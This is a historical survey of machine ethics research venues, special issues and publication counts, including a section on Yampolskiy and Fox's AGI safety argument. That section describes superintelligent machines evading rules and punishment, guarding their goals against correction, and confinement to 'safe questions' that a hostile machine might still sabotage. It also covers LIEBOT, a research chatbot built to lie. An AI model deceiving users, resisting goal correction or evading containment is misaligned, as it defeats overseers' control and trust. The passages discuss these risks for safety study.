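The philosopher Vincent Müller started another series, Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI), in Thessaloniki in 2011. Its main subject was the nature of minds and computers. One speaker, for example, defended the use of several kinds of explanation in cognitive science, citing work on puzzle-solving, the learning of past tenses and robots modelled on animals.

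The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued against machine ethics at the first conference. He thought it was misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights, and wanted researchers to work on safety engineering instead. He challenged them to build systems that could prove themselves safe, even after rewriting and improving their own programs.

Yampolskiy wanted proof that the whole system would remain safe, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues had wanted proof only that each action was permissible. His standard only partly avoids the choice between moral theories, because somebody still has to decide what counts as safe. A system can also be safe without being useful, as a self-driving car would be if it never left the garage.

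### Roboticists discuss roboethics

*Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010) dates the word "roboethics" to the 2004 Sanremo symposium, but another account traces it to a 2002 workshop. Veruggio soon took the subject to the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), one of the main conferences in robotics. The first ICRA workshop on roboethics met in Barcelona on 18 April 2005, more than six months before the Arlington meeting.

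In *The Birth of Roboethics*, his abstract for that workshop, Veruggio (2005) wrote that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of dramatic events, by which time many people wanted to stop the research altogether. Roboticists might avoid this by considering ethics early. His argument is about the conduct of a profession, and it would apply just as well to robots that never make a moral decision.

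The workshop was held again every two years, in Rome, Kobe and Shanghai. In Rome, *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* (Scheutz and Crowell, 2007) discussed the social and ethical implications of autonomous robots. In Kobe, *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (Scheutz, 2009) warned about people becoming attached to robots that cannot return the feeling.

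Moral Machines (2008) carried the call for papers for the full-day Kobe workshop on 19 May 2009. The call's suggested topics included robots and the job market, children and old people, legal liability, medicine, warfare, and nuclear waste cleanup. How to program a robot to behave ethically was not among them, although Arkin, who designed the "ethical governor" for military drones, was one of the organisers.

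Two years later, the organisers added such a topic, "Decision procedures/algorithms for moral behavior". It was one of ten in the call for the IEEE RAS Technical Committee on Roboethics' *Fourth Workshop on Roboethics* in Shanghai. The organisers explained that robots which learn while they work would become harder to predict, so it might no longer be enough to ask whether designers and operators are responsible. They allowed only a week, from 28 February to 7 March, to choose the papers. Reviewers can hardly check an algorithm closely in that time, but they can judge whether a two-page abstract would start a useful discussion.

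Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, complained that people sometimes fail to distinguish robot ethics from machine ethics. He considered questions about people's dealings with robots more important in practice, because people already faced these questions. Most participants at ICRA apparently agreed. They built robots, and journalists and governments might actually ask them about jobs, liability and weapons.

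### Robo-Philosophy

Aarhus University held the first Robo-Philosophy conference in August 2014, with machine ethics as only part of its subject. The organisers, Johanna Seibt, Raul Hakli and Marco Nørskov, wrote in Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy* (2014) that, as far as they knew, it was the first event on social robots to bring together all the main branches of philosophy. They saw three questions running through its 46 talks: whether some human abilities cannot be simulated, whether people need new concepts for their dealings with robots, and whether people should want social robots at all.

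It did get two of the plenary lectures. Sullins thought that armed forces would want moral machines quickly, so philosophers had to tell engineers which parts of their discussions could be put into a design. He believed that a modest level of ethical agency was possible. He had set a fairly demanding standard for a moral agent in his 2006 article on the subject. According to its abstract, which Capurro reproduces, the robot must be largely independent of its programmers and operators, people must be able to explain its behaviour only by ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and it must show an understanding of its responsibility to others. A robot could meet all three requirements without being a person.

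Wallach's lecture was more surprising because he questioned a claim that he and the Andersons had long made, that building moral machines teaches people something about ethics. He asked whether this was "merely hyperbole offered by pioneers in this new field". It was still unclear whether a computer could carry out the calculations that utilitarianism or Kant's test requires. He also asked philosophers what their study of ethics is for if it does not lead to principles definite enough to program.

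The psychologist Bertram Malle approached the subject from human abilities. Malle, in *Moral Competence in Robots?*, lists five things that a social robot should ideally have:

- a system of norms
- a moral vocabulary
- moral cognition and affect, meaning the ability to judge and to respond emotionally
- moral decision making and action
- moral communication

The Andersons' programs dealt mainly with making decisions. According to Malle's list, a robot that knocks over a vase should also recognise that it did something wrong and be able to discuss it with the owner.

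Sullins's interest in practical wisdom, the subject of a 2011 keynote, spread to other researchers. At the 2016 conference, a plenary speaker asked whether logicians could engineer a robot with phronesis, or practical wisdom. In the abstract at Aarhus University, the speaker describes this reasoning as holistic, affective, balanced and creative, and admits that none of these words is formal enough to program. Members of a large, funded American project on morally competent robots also took up the subject at a Robo-Philosophy workshop. According to the workshop page at Aarhus University, they thought that such a robot would arguably have to act knowingly on virtue ethics, and so would need to understand practical wisdom and perhaps have it.

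### The lying chatbot in Kraków

In November 2016 the Jagiellonian University in Kraków held a two-day conference on machine ethics and machine law. Bipin Indurkhya, Bartosz Brożek and Georgi Stojanov chaired it, and Asaro and Bryson were on the programme committee. Jagiellonian University's *Machine Ethics and Machine Law* (2016) lists twenty papers. Judging by their titles, about eight concern machine ethics, a far higher share than at IACAP in 2011. Most of the others are about legal questions, such as whether software can be guilty of a crime.

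Oliver Bendel, Kevin Schwegler and Bradley Richards presented LIEBOT, a chatbot that lies, which is the opposite of what machine ethicists usually want. It lies especially about energy drinks and about Basel as a tourist destination. Its cartoon face has a nose that can grow like Pinocchio's. The team wanted to find out how machines might mislead people, so that developers could prevent it and users could recognise it.

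They described ten ways of lying and built most of them into the program. One replaces words using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. To replace "car", LIEBOT goes up one level to "motor vehicle" and another to "self-propelled vehicle". It then goes down a different branch, through "locomotive", and may end at "electric locomotive". An earlier version went up only one level, and the replacements were often too similar to the original word to make an interesting lie.

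Another method uses a search engine. When asked who the President of the United States is, LIEBOT looks up the correct answer, searches for that name and picks one of the names that people also search for. In the summer of 2016 it answered "Donald Trump", which the team called "certainly a lie". Trump had won the election by the time of the conference, and the answer would be true two months later.

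As the example shows, LIEBOT does not check that its new answer is false, so it may tell the truth by accident. Bendel and colleagues knew that some of their methods did not always produce a falsehood. They discussed the view that robots cannot lie because they do not know the truth, and replied that "lie" was still the natural word for what a machine does when it intentionally distorts the truth. Bendel's team intended LIEBOT to distort the truth, but whether a chatbot itself has intentions is the same question that Johnson and Floridi had argued about.

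Frodo Podschwadek argued that full artificial moral agents must be fallible, which is close to what Beavers had said about Kant. Bryson wanted designers to make it obvious that robots are machines. In reply, Indurkhya pointed out that people were putting robotic parts into their bodies and brains, which was making the line between humans and robots less clear. This is a problem for anyone who relies on that line. But people with brain implants are still people, and Bryson could accept that without changing her advice about robots.

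### Who came, and where the papers went

In 2011 IACAP paid travel bursaries to some younger researchers for the first time in its 25 years, and it invited Cameron Buckner, the winner of its award for graduate research, to give a keynote. Students also built some of the systems, such as LIEBOT, which Schwegler programmed for his bachelor's thesis in business informatics.

Machine learning researchers were much rarer. None of the 90 titles at Aarhus in 2011 mentions machine learning. Neither do the 20 in Kraków, although that conference came eight months after AlphaGo, a program that had learned partly by playing against itself, beat one of the world's best Go players. Some of the papers did involve it, though. A Portuguese team in Kraków, for instance, wanted to combine logic with neural networks to help judges distinguish degrees of guilt in software. At IACAP's own conference in Ferrara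 that June, the speakers on the last morning discussed computational complexity, the web's effect on thinking, telepresence and distraction (IACAP, 2016).

Experiments were also rare, and those on the programmes tended to study people. At Robo-Philosophy in 2014, the psychologist Peter Kahn presented three studies with a humanoid robot called Robovie. He had asked whether people think such a robot can have moral standing, whether they hold it accountable when it harms someone, and whether they will keep its secrets from another human. In Kraków, Sophie van der Woerdt and Willem Haselager spoke about how people assign responsibility when a robot fails. Such studies can show how people would react to an ethical robot, but not whether anyone has built one.

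Some of these conferences' proceedings are easier to find than others. Robo-Philosophy's papers were published as books by IOS Press, an academic publisher whose books are well covered by libraries and databases. A small German press published IACAP's 2011 proceedings with money from a research institute in Paderborn. One copy of the whole volume is online under the title of a single paper, Daniel Hromada's "The Central Problem of Roboethics". The Kraków proceedings were published only electronically, and a copy survives in the repository of a university in Skopje.

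## Special issues of ethics, philosophy and cognitive-science journals, 2010–2017

Other papers on ethics and machines appeared in journals instead of conference proceedings. Two special issues, of *Philosophy & Technology* in 2014 and *Connection Science* in 2017, grew out of AISB symposia. Five more collections came out between 2010 and 2017:

| Journal and year | Guest editors | Theme | Articles | On building ethical machines |
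|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interaction Studies*, 2010 | None named | Robot nannies | 20 | 0 |
| *Ethics and Information Technology*, 2010 | Anthony Beavers | Robot ethics and human ethics | 8 | About 4 |
| *Philosophy & Technology*, 2011 | John Sullins | Open questions in roboethics, mainly war | Not counted | Not counted |
| *Topoi*, 2013 | Marcello Guarini | Machine ethics | 5 | 4 |
| *Minds and Machines*, 2017 | Paula Boddington, Peter Millican and Michael Wooldridge | Ethics and artificial intelligence | 4 | 1 |

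The counts in the last column are based on titles and editors' summaries, and they include papers on whether machines can act ethically at all. They total about 9 of the 37 pieces in the four collections that have a count.

### Must a moral theory work in a machine?

Beavers edited the September 2010 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*. *Special Issue of ETIN* (2010), a preview on the blog Moral Machines, lists eight articles and three book reviews. Wallach wrote the opening article. All three reviews, including one by Beavers, were of Wallach and Allen's book.

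The editorial defends the claim that machine ethics helps people to understand human ethics. Its argument has four steps:

1. Engineers need exact instructions, so vague intuitions about right and wrong are no use to them.
2. People who want to build a moral machine therefore have to work out their moral theories in detail.
3. If they succeed, they have shown one way in which humans might make moral decisions, but not that humans actually do it that way.
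4. If nobody can turn a theory into a specification and get a machine to run it, there is strong reason to think the theory false, or at least unworkable.

The problem is mostly in the fourth step. Suppose a team tries for ten years to program Aristotle's ethics and fails. Aristotle may have been wrong, but the team may also have lacked skill, or the computer may have lacked the experience that he thought a wise person needs. Groff and Symons (2023), who use Aristotle to test the limits of machines' moral capacities, point out that different moral theories assume agents with different capacities. The failure might therefore be evidence only about the machine, not the theory. It might also be temporary. In 2010 no program could discuss an unfamiliar moral dilemma in ordinary language, and now many can, though moral theories have hardly changed.

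Some philosophers would also reject the demand for a specification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Aristotle warned against seeking too much exactness in ethics and thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". If he was right, a complete specification would indicate a mistake. Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in a similar situation. A program that always gives the same answer for the same facts doesn't account for who faces the dilemma.

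Many utilitarians also reply by distinguishing what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do. Nobody can trace all the effects of an action, so a utilitarian may advise people to follow simpler rules and still hold that the effects are what make the action right. The theory could be true even if it were unworkable as a guide to daily life because no person or machine could ever apply it.

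The test is also too easy to pass. Jeremy ran on an ordinary computer, although its programmers rejected the theory it implemented, and "obey whoever spoke last" would be even easier to program. At best, the test can rule out some theories, and the bad ones that remain may be simpler to implement than the good ones.

A weaker version of the argument is sound. People who try to program a theory find gaps that readers can overlook, as the Andersons did with Ross's missing decision procedure and Powers did with Kant's test of maxims, and those gaps matter to people too. But the editorial exaggerates when it also says that moral philosophy had lacked this perspective since it began. Bentham had already treated ethics as arithmetic, and Peter Danielson, a contributor to the issue, had published a book about virtuous robots in 1992.

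Beavers himself worried about what such a standard would do to conscience, in his 2011 IACAP address and in a book chapter, *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* (2011).

About half of the articles were on other subjects, such as digital warfare and robots with biological brains. Coeckelbergh, who spoke in Birmingham two years later, proposed in one of his two articles that robots' moral standing be based on social relations. Harris (2022) cites that article in *The History of AI Rights Research* as an example of scholarly work on AI rights, and finds that researchers on the subject often seemed unaware of each other's work. Contributors Beavers, Kevin Warwick, Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson also appear in the contents list of the MIT Press book *Robot Ethics*, which Stanford CIS (2011) put online.

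### Practical and reflexive motives

The editorial discussed what people can learn from trying to build a moral machine. Guarini called this the reflexive motive for machine ethics and distinguished it from the practical motive of wanting a machine to do some job. A hospital that needs a robot to respond properly when patients refuse medicine has a practical motive, while a philosopher who builds the same robot to learn how autonomy should weigh against harm has a reflexive one. Somebody could easily have both motives.

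Guarini preferred these terms to "engineering" and "philosophical". The hospital's engineers must also decide which ethical constraints are appropriate, and the philosopher needs computing and evidence about people.

Guarini edited the *Topoi* issue and sorted most of its papers by whether their motives were practical or reflexive. Gregory Reed and Nicholas Jones had the practical motive of finding out whether a "metric of evil" could help with military decisions. Powers's motive was reflexive. He suggested that a computer might be a moral agent without being a moral patient, the reverse of a baby's position. Bello and Bringsjord had both motives. They studied how people decide who caused an event, both to understand human ethics and to help machines make similar judgements and interact better with people.

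### Guarini's network of moral cases

In his own paper, Guarini trained a small neural network, the Moral Case Classifier, and then examined how it had arranged the cases it learned. In each case, Jack or Jill kills somebody or allows somebody to die. The descriptions draw on six motives and eight consequences, such as revenge or saving many innocent lives. The network takes in one phrase at a time and keeps a copy of its previous state as a kind of memory. Its target output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

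The network has 24 "hidden" units between its input and its output. Their values place each case at a point in 24-dimensional space, and Guarini treated closeness in that space as similarity. To see the pattern, he drew each case as a cone whose position, size, direction and colours showed 14 dimensions at once.

He wanted to understand arguments by analogy, such as the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. In her example, you wake up and find that somebody has connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, then abortion after rape is also permissible, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another.

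Guarini trained his network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. After training on four examples of each, it classified all 33 test cases of each kind accordingly. In the hidden units, however, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Similarly, a person may think abortion after rape is wrong and still see that it resembles Thomson's violinist case.

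This result depends on Guarini's use of the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a group is. Suppose one group of cases is centred on 0 with a typical spread of 1, and another on 10 with a spread of 4. A new case at 4 is nearer to 0 in ordinary units. But it is 4 ÷ 1 = 4 spreads from the centre of the narrow group and only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 spreads from that of the wide one, so by this measure it is more similar to the wide group.

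Guarini explained the mismatch with contributory standards, under which a feature such as killing always counts in the same direction, though its weight can vary. The network classified a case in which Jack simply kills Jill as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a blank and kept only the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He concluded that the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden units, and that the reverse is true at the output.

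The particularist Jonathan Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without moral standards. Nobody had written a standard into Guarini's network, yet the cases made most sense if it had learned some. Guarini argued that if killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why each part moved a case in its own direction.

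The network was very simple, as Guarini admitted. For example, rape and enslavement both violate someone's autonomy, but because their descriptions share no words, the network could not detect the resemblance unless someone trained it on the concept. A particularist could also object that Guarini had chosen both the phrases and the verdicts. If his verdicts already followed contributory standards, a network trained on them would probably follow those standards too. It would be interesting to train a network on cases in which the same motive sometimes excuses an action and sometimes makes it worse.

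### Yampolskiy and Fox on safety engineering

The *Topoi* issue opens with an attack on machine ethics, Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which expanded the talk that Yampolskiy had given in Thessaloniki. Joshua Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. Yampolskiy and Fox complained that most papers on machine ethics only argued about which school of human ethics to program, and that these papers dealt with machines no more intelligent than people.

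Yampolskiy and Fox were mainly concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, and argued as follows:

1. People behave well partly because they fear punishment and benefit from cooperation. A machine much more powerful than us could escape punishment and would need nothing that we could offer.
2. Rules would not hold it, because it could find ways round them.
3. Intelligence does not guarantee good values. A machine could pursue almost any goal intelligently, and most possible goals have nothing to do with human welfare.
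4. The machine would not correct its goals later. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. A machine would protect its existing goals for the same sort of reason.
5. Almost any goal takes resources, including ones that people need to survive.
6. Designers must therefore give the machine the right goals at the start, and make sure that it keeps them as it improves itself.

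Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a machine's goals to cover all human values together, because a single good goal would not be enough. A machine that cared only about happiness might wire up the pleasure centres of everybody's brains, which is a problem for Hibbard's plan to reward machines for making people happy.

They admitted that the proof of safety Yampolskiy had demanded in Thessaloniki might be impossible. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which limits what a consistent formal system can prove about its own reliability. A machine might therefore be unable to prove that a successor which reasons in the same way is safe.

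In the meantime, researchers could keep the machine isolated and ask it only "safe questions", to which people already know the possible answers. For instance, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, could ask which to try first. The answer is so short that it can hardly hide a message. A hostile machine could still slow progress, although Yampolskiy and Fox say that the answer can only speed it up. If exactly one of the cures works, a scientist who tosses a coin will find it after 4.5 years on average, but one who follows a machine that always picks the wrong cure will take six.

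They called it unethical to research artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at roughly human level or above) without careful safety design in advance. They wanted review boards like those in medicine to check each proposal, with the power to restrict or ban it. Like Bryson in Birmingham, they thought designers should avoid giving machines features that would entitle them to rights.

Their criticism of machine ethics is partly fair, because rules that work for a pill reminder would not restrain a machine that could outwit the people who wrote them. But they described human values as complex and inconsistent, so anyone turning those values into a goal would face the problem that the philosophers they criticised were working on.

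The paper's inclusion in this issue matters because the Arlington organisers had turned down Hibbard's paper on superintelligent machines in 2005. Eight years later, Guarini, who had spoken at Arlington, opened a machine ethics issue with a paper on the same subject, although he thought that people generally do not count the question of which intelligent machines to build as part of machine ethics. None of the other four papers replied to its attack.

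Yampolskiy and Fox called for new journals and conferences on the ethics of AGI rather than asking to join machine ethics, and people who shared their concerns built up a separate literature. In 2014 Müller edited an issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* on the risks of general AI. It included Miles Brundage's paper on the limitations of machine ethics and another paper by Yampolskiy. MIRI (2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, described general intelligence as a unique challenge for safety. The term "AI safety engineering" also appears in *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety*. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, later surveyed what they called an emerging field. It is hard to say how much of this literature came from the *Topoi* paper, because several people were making similar arguments.

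### A model of moral decisions

Cognitive scientists had a different reason to be interested in moral machines. They wanted to explain how people think. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) published *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* in the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science*. They aimed to show that many moral decisions can use the same mental machinery as other decisions and need no special moral faculty.

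They used LIDA, a model of the mind that Stan Franklin's group had developed from the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. LIDA works in short cycles:

1. The agent takes in information from its senses and recognises objects, situations and feelings.
2. These bring up related memories, and the agent builds a picture of its current situation.
3. Parts of this picture compete for its attention.
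4. The agent broadcasts the winning part to all its other processes. In Baars's theory, the contents of this broadcast are what a person is conscious of.
5. The broadcast activates possible actions that suit the situation. The agent selects one and carries it out.

In people, each cycle would take about 0.3 seconds, and because the cycles overlap, there would be five to ten of them every second. Most moral choices take only one cycle. Each feeling is positive or negative and influences the choice by making some actions more likely than others.

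An unfamiliar problem takes longer. Suppose you are tempted to copy Photoshop from your office computer to the one at home. In LIDA, a small process called a proposer brings the idea to attention and starts a timer. The idea calls up the rule against stealing, which an objector process uses to stop and reset the timer. A supporter process then brings up the fact that you would mostly use the program for work, and the timer starts again. If the time runs out without another objection, you copy the program. To keep this from going on forever, the timer allows less time at each restart, and each idea gets weaker every time it comes to attention.

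After enough decisions of this kind, the agent can learn a rule such as "don't copy software without a licence" and link it to a bad feeling. From then on, the rule keeps the proposal from coming up at all.

The model shows how rules and feelings could work together, which most earlier programs did not attempt. But it also lets a strong temptation outlast a weak but correct objection, and a deadline can end deliberation before the objection is answered. People behave this way too, though it seems a poor thing to copy in a machine. Wallach and colleagues called LIDA morally neutral and said that an agent built on it might follow strong impulses without considering others.

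Wallach, Franklin and Allen had not built the moral agent they described in 2010. An earlier program, IDA, found new postings for US sailors. Only parts of its successor, LIDA, ran, and it had no way to represent what other people believe or intend. By the standard of that year's editorial in *Ethics and Information Technology*, they had specified a machine but not yet built a working one.

They also didn't compare LIDA's moral decisions with those of real people. Such a comparison can show that a model is wrong, which a plausible story about Photoshop can't do. *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) had already described a program based on psychological findings about utilitarian and rule-based reasoning. Bretz and Sun (2018), in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, later compared two computer models and concluded that one based on people's motives was more accurate than one based on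 a conflict between emotion and reason.

Wallach, Allen and Franklin's follow-up, *Consciousness And Ethics* (2011), proposed that consciousness plays a part in most, if not all, moral decisions. By consciousness they mainly meant the function of the broadcast in LIDA. Torrance, who tied moral standing to the capacity to feel, would have required more than this function.

### The robot nannies debate

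In 2010, Interaction Studies published "The crying shame of robot nannies", a 30-page target article by Noel and Amanda Sharkey, followed by 18 commentaries totalling 111 pages and a 12-page reply from the Sharkeys. This format is common in psychology.

The commentators disagreed widely, as their titles show. Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse thought it was "too early to worry", and Bryson wrote that robot nannies probably wouldn't do much psychological damage. Blay Whitby called them "oversold, unregulated, and unethical". Wallach asked whether applied ethicists were naysayers or problem solvers. Others wrote about attachment and child development, and two Japanese researchers proposed, as a tool for teachers, a robot that children would look after.

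This was a debate in robot ethics, and none of the titles refers to how a robot nanny should itself decide what to do, for example when a child runs towards a road. Still, the format had an advantage over the special issues, because the Sharkeys had to answer their critics in print. If *Topoi* had treated Yampolskiy and Fox's paper this way, the Andersons or Bringsjord might have had to defend machine ethics against them.

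### War and moral uncertainty

Sullins introduced the 2011 issue of *Philosophy & Technology* with ten open questions in roboethics. Only one was mainly about how a machine could recognise an ethical problem and choose a theory to deal with it. The others included privacy, sex robots, driverless vehicles and who is to blame when a robot does harm. He considered military robots the most important subject by far, and said war dominated the discussion. Part of that subject belonged to machine ethics, since he asked whether engineers could program the laws of war into a weapon. But he thought machines making their own ethical decisions were still only theoretical, and advised his colleagues to pay more attention to remote-controlled robots, which armies already had.

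The 2017 special issue of *Minds and Machines* resulted from a grant from the Future of Life Institute and a workshop at an AI conference in New York. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge introduce its four papers in *Minds and Machines Special Edition*. In the one on building ethical machines, Kyle Bogosian asks what a machine should do when nobody is sure which moral theory is correct.

Bogosian adopted an idea of the philosopher William MacAskill, in which the theories vote and the more probable ones have more votes. Suppose a care robot has three options when a patient refuses medicine. In a much simplified version of the vote, each theory gives 2 points to the option it likes best, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst:

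| Theory and its probability | Accept the refusal | Remind the patient again | Call the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 40% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, 35% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C, 25% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 |

The robot would remind the patient again, although only the least probable theory ranks that option first.

This would let designers build a machine without first settling the disagreements that Allen and colleagues had pointed out in 2006. But somebody still has to set the probabilities, and people may disagree about those too. Bogosian accepted that there would be some errors and saw no alternative, but Boddington and colleagues suggested keeping a human involved in the decision. They also objected that the method assumes there is one correct theory to find, and that a vote between rival theories may be politics rather than ethics. The method suits consequentialists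 better than people with absolute principles. For example, if theory B absolutely forbids accepting the refusal, its 0 in the table looks the same as a mild preference for something else.

The other three papers were about the regulation of automated trading, the law on robots, and the way people talk about AI. In the last, Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson argued that the word "autonomy" misleads the public into fearing machines. They thought people who predict disasters from superintelligence forget how much human cooperation a machine would need. Yampolskiy and Fox had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not need human cooperation.

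## How much machine ethics reached the main AI and machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers had little reason to read these journals. They published mainly at conferences, above all NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Other AI researchers sent much of their best work to AAAI's annual conference or the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Two counts, one of words in titles and one of published systems, show roughly how much machine ethics appeared at these conferences.

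### Ethics keywords in titles

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for 28 keywords such as "ethical", "moral", "privacy" and "unemployment". They left out words such as "control" and "social", which mostly turned up in papers on control systems and social networks. They also checked the matches by hand and removed any that had nothing to do with ethics. Of the papers searched, 59,352 came from the four conferences above and two in robotics, ICRA and IROS (Intelligent Robots and Systems). The rest, a little under half, came from journals.

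They published the matches for each year, but the number of papers only for the whole period, which ends in 2017 and starts in the 1980s for the older conferences. The rates in the last column of this table therefore cover all years:

| Conference | Matches, 2005–2017 | Highest yearly rate, 2005–2017 | Papers, all years | Matches, all years | Matches per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 50 | 1.9% | 7,179 | 55 | 7.7 |
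| IJCAI | 35 | 1.1% | 7,723 | 40 | 5.2 |
| NIPS | 13 | 0.5% | 6,509 | 16 | 2.5 |
| ICML | 5 | 0.7% | 3,568 | 7 | 2.0 |
| ICRA | 12 | 0.4% | 19,368 | 31 | 1.6 |
| IROS | 15 | 0.5% | 15,005 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Total | 130 | | 59,352 | 169 | 2.8 |

(The IJCAI figures leave out a stray "1" printed under 2010, a year in which IJCAI did not meet.)

From 2005 to 2017, NIPS averaged one keyword match a year in its titles and AAAI nearly four. ICML had none from 2005 to 2014. Over all years, AAAI's rate was about three times that of NIPS but still below one in a hundred. There may be slightly fewer papers than matches, because a title containing both "privacy" and "security" counts twice.

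Prates and colleagues saw growing interest at AAAI and IJCAI and no clear trend at the other four conferences. At AAAI, the number of matches rose from six in 2011 to eight in 2017, but the rate fell from 1.9% to 1.0% because the conference had more than doubled in size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a collection of statistics, extends the count to 2019 and shows the same pattern, with many more matches after 2015 but still a low average per title.

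Prates and colleagues compared ethics keywords with two other lists, one of classical AI terms such as "planning", "logic" and "learning", and one of fashionable terms such as "deep learning" and "neural network". Ethics keywords appeared far less often than either. The fashionable terms had peaked in the late 1980s because of developments in neural networks, and they rose again from the early 2010s without a similar rise in ethics. The gap was even larger at the robotics conferences. But this comparison makes ethics look unduly small, since "learning" or "robot" describes nearly everything at some of these conferences. A single narrow topic, such as scheduling, would have been a fairer comparison.

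### How well the keywords measure machine ethics

Most of the keywords concern what people do with AI. A paper on training a medical program without exposing patients' records would probably have "privacy" in its title, but it would not concern how a machine should behave. "Security", "employment" and "law" raise the count in the same way. Checking by hand would not remove such papers, because Prates and colleagues were interested in AI ethics as a whole and took some of their keywords from the topics of a new conference on AI, ethics and society. The 18 matches at NIPS and ICML are therefore an upper limit on the number of machine ethics papers with one of these words in the title, and the real number is probably much lower.

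Some relevant papers have none of the keywords in their titles. In 2017 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord published "On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect" at IJCAI. The doctrine is a principle of moral philosophy about actions with both good and bad effects. Another example, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", appeared at NIPS in 2016. In it, a robot has to work out what a person wants while helping that person, which is a problem in AI alignment more than in machine ethics.

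Prates and colleagues tried to find out how much they missed by reading only titles. When an ethics keyword appeared in an abstract, it also appeared in the title 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for other keywords. Reading only titles therefore misses a smaller share of ethics keywords than of other keywords. At these rates, if titles contained 50 technical keywords for every ethics keyword, abstracts would contain about 66.

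The same figures imply that ethics keywords are nearly nine times as common in abstracts as in titles. But Prates and colleagues also counted abstracts directly for AAAI and NIPS, and found almost the same frequencies as in titles. The two results seem incompatible. If the first is right, NIPS may have had more than a hundred abstracts with an ethics keyword between 2005 and 2017, although one word in an abstract is weak evidence of what a paper is about.

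The journal results are stranger. Prates and colleagues grouped several IEEE journals on subjects such as fuzzy systems, neural networks and speech processing. According to their table, this group had 920 matches from 2005 to 2017, seven times as many as all six conferences together. The two specialist AI journals in the study had 17 in total over the same period. The IEEE group's rate for 1992 was 0.32, which would mean that nearly a third of the titles were about ethics, but in their text they report that computing journals reach only 0.08.

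The Andersons' 2006 special issue could account for at most eight of the group's 47 matches that year, and only if the group includes *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Some technical uses of "law" may have got past the check, since engineers call a formula that steers a machine a "control law". The column may also contain a mistake. Without a list of the matching titles to check, these figures are not good evidence that engineers were writing about ethics.

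Prates and colleagues expected another objection, that researchers discussed ethics at workshops and small seminars. They replied that the topic was still missing from the main tracks, and suggested that the leading conferences give it its own tracks. The objection matters more for machine ethics than for most subjects, because its researchers mostly met at workshops and symposia, including several at AAAI from 2015.

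### Where the systems appeared

A second measure avoids the problem of keywords in titles by starting from the machine ethics literature. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, looked for every paper that describes an ethical machine in enough detail to build it. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of the field's names, such as "machine ethics" or "roboethics", and kept 37 of the 706 results. They then looked through related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new. They excluded programs designed to behave badly, such as the lying chatbot from Kraków.

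They ended up with 49 papers on 48 machines, published between 1994 and 2018. Their reference list shows where each paper appeared:

| Kind of publication | Papers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | 17 | AAAI 3; AAMAS 2; Cognitive Science Society 2; IJCAI, IAAI, ICRA and IROS 1 each; smaller conferences 6 |
| Journals and magazines | 16 | 14 different titles |
| Workshops and symposia | 10 | AAAI 7; others 3 |
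| Book chapters | 5 | Four different books |
| Technical reports | 1 | Georgia Institute of Technology |
| NIPS and ICML | 0 | |

AAMAS is the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, and IAAI is AAAI's conference on applications of AI.

None of the 49 papers appeared at either of the main machine learning conferences. AAAI's workshops and symposia account for seven, more than twice as many as its main conference. The journal articles are even more scattered, with no journal publishing more than two.

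This measure also has weaknesses. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not search the proceedings of NIPS or ICML directly, so they could find a paper published there only through a general database or related work. Their search could easily have missed papers that described an ethical machine without using any of the field's names. They also chose the most detailed paper on each system, which favours journals when a team published a short conference paper followed by a longer article. These problems might hide a few papers, but probably not a large body of machine ethics at NIPS.

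The methods were also distant from machine learning. Logic was the most common technique, and only five of the 49 papers relied on learning alone, including Guarini's, which trained a neural network on moral cases. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples.

Tolmeijer and colleagues found that the field was also divided internally, into clusters of researchers with little communication between them. Different clusters worked, for example, on norms for groups of agents, on translating ethical theories into logic, or on learning.

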